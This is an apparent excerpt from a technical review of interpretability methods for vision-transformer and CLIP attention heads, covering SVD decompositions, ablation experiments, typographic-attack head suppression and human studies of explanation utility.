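Gentile and colleagues apply SVD to the OV parts of CLIP heads in *From Weights to Concepts*, using a method they call SITH. For each head, they:

1. Multiply the value and output weights to get $W_{OV}$.
2. Compute its reading and writing directions.
3. Project each direction into the space that CLIP's images and captions share.
4. Describe it as a weighted sum of a few concepts.
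5. Find photographs whose CLS token at that layer points most nearly in the same direction.

The third step has to correct for the way CLIP's image vectors and text vectors cluster in separate regions of the shared space. Gentile and colleagues subtract the average image vector from each projected direction and the average text vector from each concept. The average image vector comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned images, although they describe the method as data-free.

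Listing the nearest concepts would be the simplest way to label a direction. However, a direction that represents a red apple might then get only "red" or only "apple". Gentile and colleagues instead use an algorithm called COMP, which builds up a short list from ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million concepts. COMP first chooses the concept closest to the direction. It then repeatedly works out which part of the direction remains unexplained, $r$, and adds the concept $\gamma$ with the highest value of

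$$r\cdot\gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\gamma\cdot\gamma_s ,$$

where $S$ is the list so far. The first term favours concepts that explain more of the direction, and the second favours concepts that resemble those already on the list. All the weights in the final sum must be positive or zero.

The second term makes the labels easier to read, but it can hide a second meaning, so a coherent list is weak evidence that a direction has only one. Suppose the list contains only "red" and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the value Gentile and colleagues used for their examples. "Telephone" matches the unexplained part with a score of 0.30 and has a similarity of 0.1 to "red". "Scarlet" has a match score of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.8. Their totals are 0.33 and 0.44, so COMP adds "scarlet", although "telephone" matches the unexplained part better.

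Gentile and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how coherent the lists were. Lists of nearest concepts were coherent but reconstructed the directions poorly. Without the similarity term, the reconstructions were better but the lists were less coherent. COMP gave a better balance of coherence and reconstruction. Even 50 concepts did not reconstruct every direction perfectly, but replacing the last layer's writing directions with their reconstructions had a negligible effect on accuracy on four classification datasets.

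The huge pool of concepts also makes it more likely that one of them will fit any given direction. Labelling random directions with the same procedure would show how coherent a list of concepts can be by chance.

### Colours, materials and letters

The main analysis covers the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which have 64 heads and 4,096 pairs of directions. In several heads, the strongest pairs share a theme. These are the five strongest in head 8 of layer 23, with Gentile and colleagues' summaries of the labels:

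| Pair | Reading direction | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellowish | Red |
| 2 | Orange | Purple |
| 3 | Yellow | Blue |
| 4 | Light green | Orange |
| 5 | Brown | Yellow-blue |

Other heads have directions for materials, people, letters or locations. Similar colour heads appear in a smaller and a larger OpenCLIP model. These are selected examples, and Gentile and colleagues don't report how many of the 64 heads have no clear theme.

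The table is hard to interpret, partly because of the signs. Reversing both directions in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so the second pair, which seems to suggest that the head turns orange patches purple, equally means that the opposite of orange produces the opposite of purple. COMP uses only positive weights, so it labels just one end of each direction. Labelling both ends would make the pairs clearer. For example, the opposite of orange might turn out to be blue, and the head might mainly distinguish between the two.

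The labels for reading directions are also less reliable. CLIP's final projection is meant for the residual stream at the end of the network, but the head reads an earlier version. In the last layer, reconstructions were slightly worse for reading directions than for writing directions. They were also worse in earlier layers than in later ones.

A vision-language model judged that the retrieved photographs mostly fit the labels. But the search compares a direction with the whole CLS token, which includes contributions from every earlier layer. A photograph can therefore rank highly because another head has already written "red" to the token, even if the head in question adds almost nothing. The photographs help to check what a direction means. A separate search using the head's own output would show when the head writes in that direction.

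Gentile and colleagues say that many heads have the same role under SITH as under TextSpan, which labels heads from their outputs, but they give no figure for the agreement. For example, TextSpan described head 11 in layer 21 with phrases about Arizona and Cyprus, and SITH labelled one of the head's directions "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". Both methods use the same text encoder, so a mistake in how CLIP represents a phrase could affect both. But SITH avoids one weakness of TextSpan, which can mislabel a head if the image collection contains few examples of what the head represents.

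### Editing individual directions

Changing a singular value strengthens or weakens one pair of directions without altering the rest of the head. Gentile and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where misleading backgrounds make it harder to classify birds. GPT-5-mini rated each direction's concepts from 1 to 5 on how closely they related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then set the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero.

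| Edit to the model | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove the same number of directions at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst. The random edits show that removing directions doesn't help by itself, so the labels must carry useful information. The gain over removing whole heads is much smaller, at 2.6 percentage points for the worst group.

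Edits for other purposes had modest effects. Strengthening directions related to a task and weakening the rest raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random changes slightly lowered accuracy on all three.

The researchers also tried to make CLIP retrieve safe content in response to unsafe queries. They removed directions that GPT-5-mini rated as strongly related to unsafe content and set the singular values of those rated moderately related to −1. The share of queries with the right safe item in the top ten rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text and from 38.9% to 40.4% for images. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

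All these experiments edited many directions at once, so a few wrong labels could go unnoticed if most of the others were right. The results therefore support the labels as a group more than any particular label.

The same decomposition can describe what changes when a model learns a new task. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on three datasets and found that the heads' writing directions changed little. They then decomposed the difference between the old and new weights. For the model fine-tuned on flowers, the strongest directions in the difference had labels such as "alpine flowers". For all three datasets, a language model judged most of the directions relevant to the training data.

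### Which tokens a head matches

Applied to the QK part, SVD splits each attention logit into separate matches between a query and a key:

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k) .$$

Here $u_k$ is a direction in the attending token and $v_k$ is a direction in the token it attends to. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) treats each pair as two features that interact. Some of the interactions it describes are between an object and its background. A picture of a pair therefore needs two parts, one for each feature.

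The angle between the two directions shows what kind of match a pair makes. If they point the same way, tokens with similar content attend to each other. If they are at right angles, the pair can connect different things, such as a bird and a branch. If they point in opposite directions, a token with the feature lowers the logits of other tokens that have it. Reversing the signs of both directions doesn't change the angle, so the angle is a property of the head.

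Pan and colleagues found that in many ViTs, especially those trained to classify images, early layers attend more to similar tokens and late layers increasingly attend to dissimilar ones. The previously common view of attention as perceptual grouping, in which patches attend to similar patches and so bring together the parts of an object, therefore fits early layers better than late ones. Attention to dissimilar tokens can supply context, for instance by adding information about an animal's surroundings to a patch on the animal.

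*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found a similar trend in a ViT-B/16 trained on labels and a base-size DINOv2. In both models, the query and key directions were closely aligned in early layers and nearly at right angles in deep ones. The label-trained model also had many query-key pairs pointing in opposite directions.

BFD's split of each token into position and content also works for a single pair of query and key directions. The study estimated the position and content parts from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then measured how strongly each part lies along the pair's two directions.

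Some pairs in DINOv2 linked eyes to heads or ears to snouts, wherever they were in the image. Others followed only position, varying from left to right or in regular waves across the grid. A third group matched an object part with a location.

Each model has 9,216 pairs across its 144 heads, and most pairs specialised in one kind of match. One head could contain pairs for position alongside pairs for content, so a label such as "positional head" may describe only the average of its pairs.

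BFD defines content broadly, as anything that varies between images at the same position, so a match between two blue patches and a match between an ear and a snout both count as content. To check the separation, the study trained a linear classifier to predict a patch's position from the content part, and the classifier did no better than chance. Subtracting the average at each position makes this result likely, and the result doesn't rule out positional information that only a nonlinear method could find.

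A large singular value also doesn't guarantee that a pair affects attention, because the pair may only shift all the logits in a row equally.

### When a singular vector matches a feature

SVD always produces directions at right angles to each other, whether or not the model represents its features that way. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask when these directions should correspond to the features a head uses. They study QK weights in a small artificial model with known features, and then in language models.

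In the simplest case, the model has 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head must attend whenever the query contains one chosen feature and the key contains another. After training, the head had one large singular value, with directions that matched the two features. Franco and colleagues proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the query direction is proportional to

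$$\Bigl(\sum_n x_n x_n^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1} x_1 ,$$

where the $x_n$ are the features that can appear in the query and $x_1$ is the one that matters. The formula for the key is the same.

Suppose the feature for dogs is (1, 0), the feature for grass is (0.6, 0.8), and the head responds only to dogs. The formula gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the dog feature and is at right angles to the grass feature. An image optimised for this direction might show a dog with anything resembling grass removed, which would slightly misrepresent what the head responds to.

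The distortion may often be tolerable. When Franco and colleagues made the features in the artificial model almost as uneven as their estimate of the worst case in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75. Matching also worked well when a head had to detect several feature pairs. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, a head that detected 20 pairs gave each pair its own singular vectors, partly because training moved the important features to be at right angles to the others.

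That rearrangement matters because two overlapping features can't both match singular vectors exactly. Suppose a head matches dogs with dogs and wolves with wolves, each with a strength of 1, and the two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The singular vectors are then the sum of the two features, with a strength of 1.6, and their difference, with a strength of 0.4. A researcher would see one direction for canines in general and another that separates dogs from wolves. Both describe the matrix correctly, but neither is one of the original features.

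Near-equal singular values cause trouble even when the features are at right angles. Take a head with a strength of 5.01 for redness and 4.99 for roundness:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 4.99 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 5.01 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 4.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The change is only about 2% of the matrix's size, but it rotates the singular vectors by about 42 degrees. The first direction goes from pure redness to an almost equal mixture of redness and roundness. If the two strengths were exactly equal, any rotation of the directions would be valid, and the software would return an arbitrary one. Franco and colleagues' experiment with 20 pairs did not test this case, because they gave each pair a different target strength, from 26 down to 7.

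A head may also use more features than it has dimensions, in which case some features must share directions. Most singular vectors in the artificial model still matched a feature.

Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, so they can't compare singular vectors with them directly. Franco and colleagues instead tested the prediction that a few terms of the logit account for a head's attention to a token. This should hold if the head attends to the token because of a few features and those features match singular vectors. They measured the logit relative to the average for the other keys, which is similar to using the centred logit.

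In Pythia-160M, a small language model, one to four terms were typically enough for heads that help identify who receives something in a sentence. Results were similar for most of the heads examined in GPT-2. Randomly rotating the singular vectors in Pythia removed the pattern, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so a display that shows only the five directions with the largest singular values could leave out the ones that matter most on real inputs.

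However, the count of terms can make a head look simpler than it is, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −4, the total is 1 and the first term is enough, although all four are similar in size. The evidence is also limited to text and to heads that earlier work had already linked to one task. No comparable test has established how many terms heads in ViTs need.

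### One direction or many

Showing one image for a head assumes that a single direction accounts for most of what the head does. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, gives a rough check. Singular values of 8, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.05, with the largest direction accounting for 96% of that sum. Four equal values give a stable rank of 4, with each direction accounting for 25%.

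By this measure, the assumption looks doubtful for DINOv2. BFD found that its QK weights had a higher stable rank than those of the label-trained ViT at every layer. DINOv2's singular values fell slowly, and in deeper layers even the weaker pairs increasingly carried content. In the label-trained model they fell quickly, so a few pairs dominated each head. A small set of images can therefore reasonably summarise the label-trained model's QK weights, but this doesn't justify choosing just one. BFD presents these results mainly as plots and doesn't report how many heads have a single dominant pair.

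The singular values show how many directions a head could use, but ordinary images may use fewer. *SVD-Attention* (2026) examines whether real inputs use all the directions available in the QK weights. Basile and colleagues found that the main direction of variation in head outputs explains much less in late layers than in early ones. Representing a head with one image is therefore easier to justify for some early heads than for the late CLIP heads that researchers label most often.

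A head can also have one role without one dominant direction. The colour head in layer 23 writes red, purple, blue and orange along different directions. A row of images, each shown with its singular value and typical contribution on real photographs, would show that the head handles colour more generally, while the red image alone would suggest a red detector.

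## Switching heads off to test what they do

An ablation experiment tests what a head does by removing it and measuring which tasks get worse and which don't. If a head's top photographs and word list suggest that it carries colour information, removing it should make the model worse at telling a red apple from a green one but have little effect on counting apples. Removing a randomly chosen head from the same layer shouldn't produce this combination of results. If removing the original head damages every task, it may carry colour along with much else, or later layers may depend on it for some other reason.

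### What to put in a head's place

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which also removes any constant that the head adds for every image. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 9 and 11. Zero ablation moves it to 0, far outside that range. Later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training, so accuracy may fall even if the head carried no useful information about the image.

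The size of this shift is also partly arbitrary, because zero ablation removes a constant if it is stored in the head's value bias but keeps it if it is stored in the attention layer's output bias.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of images, which in this example changes the output by at most 1. It removes only what distinguishes one image from another, regardless of where the constant is located. The result does depend on which images are averaged, since an average over bird photographs, for example, still contains whatever the head outputs for birds in general.

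Researchers can also leave the values alone and change the attention pattern. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, multiply every weight on a patch by $\beta = 0.1$ and rescale each row to sum to 1. If a query gives the CLS token a weight of $c$, the patches together keep

$$\frac{\beta\,(1-c)}{c+\beta\,(1-c)} .$$

For $c = 0.5$, the patches' share falls from 50% to 9%, but for $c = 0.02$, it falls only from 98% to 83%. Because the same setting can suppress one head much more than another, a small effect doesn't show that a head is unimportant.

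A stronger version makes the CLS token attend only to itself. The head then writes a transformed copy of what the CLS token already holds, which may include information that earlier heads collected from the patches. The other rows of the attention pattern stay the same, so the head still moves information between patches.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a head adds 3 to an image's match with "red", and a later head uses that output to add 2 more. Subtracting the first head's term from the final sum lowers the match by 3, which is its direct effect. Removing the head and rerunning the later layers lowers the match by 5, which is its total effect. If the later head instead adds 2 only when the first head is missing, the total effect is 1.

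Gandelsman and colleagues measure direct effects, which suits TextSpan's labels because they describe what a head adds directly to CLIP's image vector. Lin and colleagues change attention while the model runs, so they measure total effects. A head that mainly supplies information to later heads could have a small direct effect and a large total one. A label based on its direct output might have little to do with that role.

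### Removing background heads from CLIP

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto scenes of water or land. CLIP tends to make mistakes when the bird and the background don't match. To reduce these mistakes, Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan phrases for the heads in the last four layers and assigned each head a role by hand. They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled "geolocation" or "image-location".

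For ViT-L/14, the effect depended on whether the background was misleading:

| Bird and background | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

This is close to what we would expect from the labels. Accuracy rose sharply where the background pointed to the wrong answer and hardly changed elsewhere, so the model could still recognise the birds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48% to 73%, and overall accuracy from 73.1% to 84.2%.

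As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. For ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy reached 57.7%. Some random sets can therefore help considerably, but the labelled heads did better by another 15 points. The advantage was smaller in the other models:

| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
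| Labelled heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Best of five random sets | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

In ViT-H/14, accuracy on waterbirds over water also fell, from 69.8% to 62.3%. The background had probably been helping the model in those images.

Choosing which heads to remove took a good deal of judgement, and another person might reasonably have chosen a different set. Gandelsman and colleagues don't list the heads they removed, though they describe head 11 in layer 21 and head 13 in layer 22 as geolocation heads, and head 2 in layer 22 as a location head. Other heads are less clear. The phrases for head 8 in layer 20, for example, include "Photo taken in Borneo" and "serene oceanside scene", but also "Vibrant urban energy".

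The experiment supports a broad label such as "background" better than a narrow one such as "geography". A model can solve Waterbirds without distinguishing a beach in Cyprus from one in Brazil. A direct test of the geography label would be to remove the same heads and measure CLIP's accuracy at identifying countries, which should fall if the label is right.

Gandelsman and colleagues' image searches with single heads are the reverse of ablation, because they keep one head and ignore the rest. The ranking uses the dot product of the head's outputs for two images:

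$$s(I, I') = c_h(I)\cdot c_h(I') .$$

Depending on the head used, the search returned images similar in colour, location or texture. This shows that a head's output contains enough information to find such images, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs that information. The researchers judged the results by eye and reported no retrieval accuracy.

The dot product also has a weakness that could affect the search. If $m$ is the head's average output and $d(I)$ is an image's difference from it, then for a fixed query image the ranking depends on

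$$m\cdot d(I') + d(I)\cdot d(I') .$$

The first term is the same for every query, so photographs that score highly on it can appear in the results for many unrelated images. Subtracting $m$ from both outputs would remove the problem.

### When a model does better without a head

Lin and colleagues switched off each of the 144 heads, one at a time, in a ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a CLIP model trained on Chinese captions. They tested how well the model found the right photograph for each caption in a validation set of 1,000 image-caption pairs. Mean recall is the average of how often the right photograph came first, in the top five and in the top ten. Removing head 6 in layer 11 raised it from 79.9% to 81.1%, and removing any one of four other heads raised it by 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points.

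Picking the best of 144 results exaggerates the gain, because some heads will look harmful by chance. Lin and colleagues next removed all the heads whose individual removal had improved recall. The gain was 2.6 points on the validation set used to choose the heads and 1.5 points on the test set. Some of the gain was therefore specific to the validation images, but much of it also appeared on the test images.

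A word list or a set of photographs can't reveal this kind of harm, because it describes what varies in a head's output, and that variation may help with one task and interfere with another. A head could respond perfectly to colour yet make caption matching worse if the captions rarely mention colour. Lin and colleagues chose heads by their effect on recall and didn't check what those heads responded to, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harmful heads were labelled accurately.

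If accuracy rises when a researcher removes a supposed background head, that doesn't by itself show that the label is right, because the model may do better without that head on that task for some other reason. The Waterbirds result is stronger evidence because the gains were concentrated on images with a misleading background.

Lin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for better combinations. It repeatedly mixes and mutates lists of heads and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Each list is scored by how much closer captions are to their own images than to the most similar wrong images. A second method gives each head a suppression strength and trains these strengths by gradient descent. On the MS COCO test set, the genetic algorithm raised the text-to-image mean recall of an OpenCLIP ViT-B from 58.9% to 61.5%, and gradient descent raised it to 60.9%.

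On another dataset, ReCoS, the genetic algorithm's choice of heads raised the share of searches with the right image in first place from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for non-natural images. A head that lowers accuracy on natural images may therefore still be useful for other kinds of image.

Other researchers use labels to choose which heads to switch off. Madasu and colleagues group CLIP heads as high, moderate or low by how consistently each head's phrases fit one concept, then use the groups in pruning experiments. They conclude that the most informative heads improve performance but also amplify bias, so a head with a clear label can still be harmful. In text-generating models, Head Pursuit (2025) found heads linked to chosen concepts, and editing about 1% of the heads changed those concepts in the output.

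### Finding the heads that respond to written words

Heads labelled as responding to writing have been tested most thoroughly. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a written word overrides the rest of the image. For example, it may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone adds the word "Goose". If a few heads transmit the information about the word, suppressing them should make CLIP choose "cat" more often and "goose" less often, with little effect on how it classifies ordinary photographs.

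TextSpan had already produced candidates, such as head 8 in layer 22 of ViT-L/14, whose first five phrases all describe photographs of single letters. In two 2026 papers, the same six researchers look for such heads without using phrases.

In the first, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, add words to the margins of 1,280 ImageNet photographs, so they know which patches contain text. They examine the heads in the last fifth of the layers. For each head, they draw random directions $u$ in the space of its values and compute how attention to each patch affects the output along $u$:

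$$g_j(u) = A_{\text{CLS},j}\,\bigl(v_j - r_{\text{CLS}}\bigr)\cdot u .$$

Here $r_{\text{CLS}}$ is the head's attention-weighted sum of values at the CLS token. A patch scores highly if the CLS token attends to it and its value lies further along $u$ than that sum. Liu and colleagues set negative scores to zero and average the rest separately over the text patches and the other patches. The head's text score for that direction is

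$$T(u) = \frac{g_{\text{text}}(u)}{g_{\text{text}}(u) + g_{\text{other}}(u)} .$$

If the averages are 0.03 for text patches and 0.01 for the others, the score is 0.75. The method then averages this score over directions and images, and selects heads that score at least about one standard deviation above the average for their layer. It uses only the CLS query, and pools over source patches before it pools over directions and images.

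Liu and colleagues explain the random directions as a lottery in which at least one is likely to match the concept of written text. However, the final score averages over all the directions, including those that match nothing. For directions drawn evenly from all sides, the average positive part of $g_j(u)$ is proportional to

$$A_{\text{CLS},j}\,\lVert v_j-r_{\text{CLS}}\rVert .$$

The method therefore roughly measures whether the head attends to text patches whose values differ from its overall output, which doesn't require finding a direction for text. This may be why the results barely changed when Liu and colleagues repeated the sampling with different random seeds. The length in the formula also depends on the arbitrary axes inside the head, so the method could rank the heads differently in two models that behave identically.

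The second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaces the random directions with learned ones. It trains a separate encoder for each head to turn that head's output into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then applies the same text score to these features and averages the results.

It also calculates a clarity score, which doesn't require knowing where text appears in an image. The score measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a feature are in CLIP's shared space. A feature for Siamese cats scores highly because its top images are similar photographs, whereas the top images for a writing feature may be a camera lens, a book and a street sign, which share little except text. Heads whose features have low average clarity may therefore respond to writing.

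Neither paper compares its heads with the other's. For ViT-B/16, suppressing the heads selected by text score gave the same accuracy in both papers: 68.7% on RTA-100, a set of typographic attacks, 74.2% on ImageNet images with added words, and 74.2% on ordinary images. Both papers therefore probably selected the same heads, or nearly the same. In larger models the results differ slightly, which suggests that the selected heads differ too. Both text scores use the same attribution formula, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

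The learned features are not essential for locating the heads. As a reference, *Label-Free Localization* suppressed heads one at a time and measured how much each recovered the correct object. It then compared this with the rankings from several scores:

| Score used to rank heads | Rank correlation, ViT-B/16 | Rank correlation, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Text score from learned features | 0.569 | 0.350 |
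| Text attribution without learned features | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Clarity score | 0.712 | 0.404 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and ablation ranked the heads in the same order. All three scores leave much of the order unexplained, especially in ViT-H/14. They are more useful for selecting a group of heads than for predicting what one head will do.

### Suppressing the response to writing

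Both papers suppress the selected heads by making the CLS token attend only to itself. The table shows accuracy at naming the object, averaged over five CLIP models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14.

| Heads selected by | RTA-100 | ImageNet with added words | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Learned features, text score | 70.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
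| Learned features, clarity score | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The models also predicted the written word less often. With Liu and colleagues' selection, they predicted it for 17% of the RTA-100 images on average, down from 38%.

A few heads account for much of the effect. In ViT-H/14, switching off only four heads, selected with a strict threshold, raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%. Switching off the 15 heads selected with the default threshold raised it to 76.3%, but switching off 24 gave no further gain.

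On average, accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one point, but the loss varied between models. For ViT-bigG/14, suppressing the heads selected by the clarity score lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. *Label-Free Localization* reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output vector was unusually long for an image without text, but this recovered less accuracy on most of the attack datasets.

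The random controls are much more thorough than those for Waterbirds. For each model, *Label-Free Localization* drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set selected by clarity. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on ImageNet images with added words.

| Model | Selected heads | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
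| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The selected heads beat every random set, though in the largest model they beat the best one by only 0.2 points. Random sets also did far more damage on ordinary images, lowering accuracy by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points depending on the model. Some random sets did well enough that a researcher who tested only one or two could easily draw one of these and conclude that the choice of heads hardly mattered.

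The label "reading heads" is still too strong. Ranking the heads with scrambled letters gave almost the same order as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.978) and a similar order in ViT-H/14 (0.794), so the text score picks out heads that respond to the form of writing, whether or not it spells anything. In ViT-B/16, even a blank or solid border predicted the effect of suppressing heads about as well as real words did, so some of its selected heads may respond to borders more generally. Borders without text were poor predictors in ViT-H/14.

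Individual features can be more specific than the head's average score suggests. When *Label-Free Localization* added words from a list of 100 to images, 69% of the features for writing in layer 11 of ViT-B/16 had the same word in at least half of their ten top images. Heads also responded differently to the same text. One head responded clearly to "pot" on a photograph of a melon but only partly to "cauliflower" on a photograph of a boar, while another did the opposite. Averaging over features and images helps to find the group but hides these differences.

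The evidence is weaker for models that pass image tokens to a language model. Many of these have no CLS token, so Liu and colleagues used the top left patch as the query when scoring heads. They assumed this patch might stand in for the CLS token, but whether it does depends on the model. When they set the selected heads' outputs to zero, average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 1.5 points in Gemma-3 12B and 1.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B, but by only 0.2 in InternVL3.5-8B.

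In a similar experiment on Gemma-3 12B, *Label-Free Localization* found that one random set of heads did about as well as the selected set on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, the selected heads scored 46.9% and the random heads 46.0%. Most of the gain in this model may therefore come from weakening the image encoder's late layers, whichever heads are removed.

### Backup heads and mixed functions

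A head's label can be right even if removing the head changes nothing, because another head may take over. The positional heads that Li and colleagues removed in their pruning study may be an example, since a head in the next layer had the same attention pattern. Removing both heads would test for this. If removing either head alone lowers accuracy by 1 point but removing both lowers it by 10, the heads can probably replace each other. ViT-B/16 has 10,296 pairs of heads, so researchers usually need a picture or another clue to decide which pairs to try.

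Removing several heads together can also help less than the sum of their separate effects. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the gains in validation recall from the five best single removals added up to 4.6 points, but removing all the harmful heads together, including those five, gained only 2.6. Chance may have inflated the single results. Some heads may also cause the same errors, so removing a second one adds little.

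Ablating a whole head can't separate its functions. The polysemantic head in HeadVis responded to line breaks, years and long words, and removing it could affect all three. A researcher who tested only line breaks would confirm one function and miss the others. A finer test removes one direction from the output and leaves the rest. With $\bar h$ as the average output and $u$ as a direction of length 1,

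$$h' = h - \bigl((h-\bar h)\cdot u\bigr)\,u .$$

If a head's average output is zero, its current output is (3, 4), and the first coordinate represents redness, replacing that coordinate with its average gives (0, 4). The model should lose information about redness but keep whatever the second coordinate represents. Removing other directions from the same head that normally vary by a similar amount would be a better control than removing other heads.

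An ablation can only show how heads affect the tasks tested. Ordinary ImageNet photographs rarely require a model to read, so a small drop in accuracy on them doesn't show that suppressing the response to writing is harmless. *Label-Free Localization* acknowledges that its method loses some legitimate text perception and leaves measuring that loss to future work. A suitable test would have the model read shop signs and product labels, where the written word is the right answer.

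## Whether the pictures predict a head's behaviour

Removing a head can show that a model needs it for some task. A good picture of the head should help people predict how it will respond to a photograph they haven't seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures an explanation's utility by how much it raises people's chance of predicting correctly.

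If people predict correctly 55% of the time without a picture and 75% of the time with one, the picture's utility is 20 percentage points. Since 2020, researchers have run such experiments on channels in convolutional networks, feed-forward neurons and features from sparse autoencoders, but not on attention heads, so the results apply to heads only by analogy.

### Predicting what activates a channel

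In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict how channels in InceptionV1 would respond to images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The correct choice was the photograph with the higher average activation over the channel's map.

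Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images as the reference. With real photographs, they reached 92% and answered almost four seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. A second group saw only one strongly activating image, and their accuracy was 64% when it was optimised and 73% when it was a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels chosen for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

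The test favours photographs because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to understand how a network treats natural images. They chose new photographs that drew some of each channel's strongest and weakest responses, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

People can pass this test by matching whole scenes. If all the reference images show birds, the photograph with a bird is probably the right answer, even if the channel responds only to beaks. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made this harder by showing two copies of the same photograph, each with a different area covered by a square. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

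Participants were 67% accurate with optimised images and 60% accurate with no reference images, a gain of only seven points. They scored 66% or 67% with real photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important area. Ignoring the references and always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave 63%. The researchers who designed the task scored at most six points higher than the other participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low figures.

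Covering parts of a photograph would be a useful test for heads as well. A head that attends to dogs' eyes and one that attends to whole dogs could have the same top photographs, but covering the eyes should affect the first head much more.

### Vision transformers and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine models, including a ViT-B trained on labels and a CLIP ViT-B. With real photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model. They scored slightly lower on the ViTs than on InceptionV1, the oldest model in the comparison. In the CLIP ViT, units in later layers were considerably easier to interpret than those in early ones.

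All the ViT units were feed-forward neurons, and the study didn't test optimised images for ViTs. The researchers rejected Ghiasi and colleagues' method because it adds so much noise that it becomes, in effect, a random search for activating images. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. This criticism applies to both the clear images for neurons and the confusing ones for queries, keys and values.

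The 80% figure also depends on extreme examples. For two convolutional models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy with reference photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. Knowing what excites a unit most was therefore little help in predicting its more ordinary responses.

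A further flaw in the two-photograph task is that people can use the weakly activating reference images alone to rule out one of the answers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, above the 50% expected from guessing. ResNet-50 had beaten the ViT by 83% to 80% in the original results, but the ViT came out ahead when scores were measured from these new baselines.

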